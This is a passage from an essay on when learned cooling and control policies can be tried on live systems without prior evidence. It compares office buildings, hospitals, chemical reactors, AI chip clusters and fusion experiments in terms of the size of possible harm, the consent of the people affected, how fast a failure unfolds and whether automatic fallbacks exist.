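Luo and colleagues could justify their trials without a prior estimate because the possible harm was small, slow and reversible, and the building managers had agreed to the arrangement. If BCOOLER controlled a plant with an average load of 500 kilowatts for 45 days and used 10% more energy than the old rules, it would waste 54,000 kilowatt-hours, or about $6,500 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A policy that used 10% less would save about $53,000 in a year at the same average load. The limits on temperature and equipment excluded harms too large to risk, as a lower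 confidence bound does in the hospital example, but they did not require data about the candidate policy, as a bound computed from records does.

If the same plant served a hospital, the rooms would warm up just as slowly, but some would contain operating tables or premature babies, and a rise of a few degrees that would annoy shoppers could injure a patient. The patients would not have agreed to the trial and often could not leave. The hospital could still try the policy without prior evidence if it let the policy cool only the offices, or if it set much narrower limits and kept a separate chiller ready, though it would then save less energy. With the original limits, it should demand evidence about the policy first.

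Consent was already incomplete at the second site, where any failure would have affected shoppers, residents and clinic patients. I am inclined to think the managers' agreement was enough, but only because managers adjust a building's cooling every day within similar limits.

A landlord who widened the limits during a heatwave and kept the savings would need the residents' consent, even if the program and cooling plant stayed the same.

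In a chemical reactor, switching back to the old control rules can come too late. Many reactions give off heat, and the heat output roughly doubles with each rise of 10°C. Suppose a reactor produces 100 kilowatts at 80°C, and its cooling at full power removes 10 kilowatts for every degree above 70°C. At 85°C the reaction produces 141 kilowatts and the cooling removes 150, so the temperature falls again. At 95°C the reaction produces 283 kilowatts and the cooling removes only 250, so the temperature keeps rising under any controller. Switching back helps only below 90°C, where heat output and cooling are equal. If the temperature can rise by 2°C a minute, a policy that acts every five minutes could take the reactor from 80°C to 90°C between two decisions. The automatic return to the old rules would have to act well before 90°C, or the engineers would need strong evidence that the policy never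 lets the temperature get near it. The learned controller for chemical and pharmaceutical cooling that Lademann and colleagues cite has run only in simulation.

Rapid changes are less dangerous if an automatic safeguard limits the harm. In liquid-cooled clusters of AI chips, power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds, too fast for an operator to help. But overheating chips slow themselves down, so a bad cooling policy mostly slows computation. Phaidra (2026), which sells a learned controller for such clusters, says live comparisons showed 75–80% smaller temperature overshoots than with well-tuned conventional control. That figure comes from a press release and has not been peer reviewed.

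Fusion experiments are faster still. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), a learned controller corrected the position of simulated plasma within about 10 to 19 milliseconds. No operator can intervene in that time, so a laboratory that tries such a controller on the real machine has to rely on automatic protection and on what it learned beforehand.
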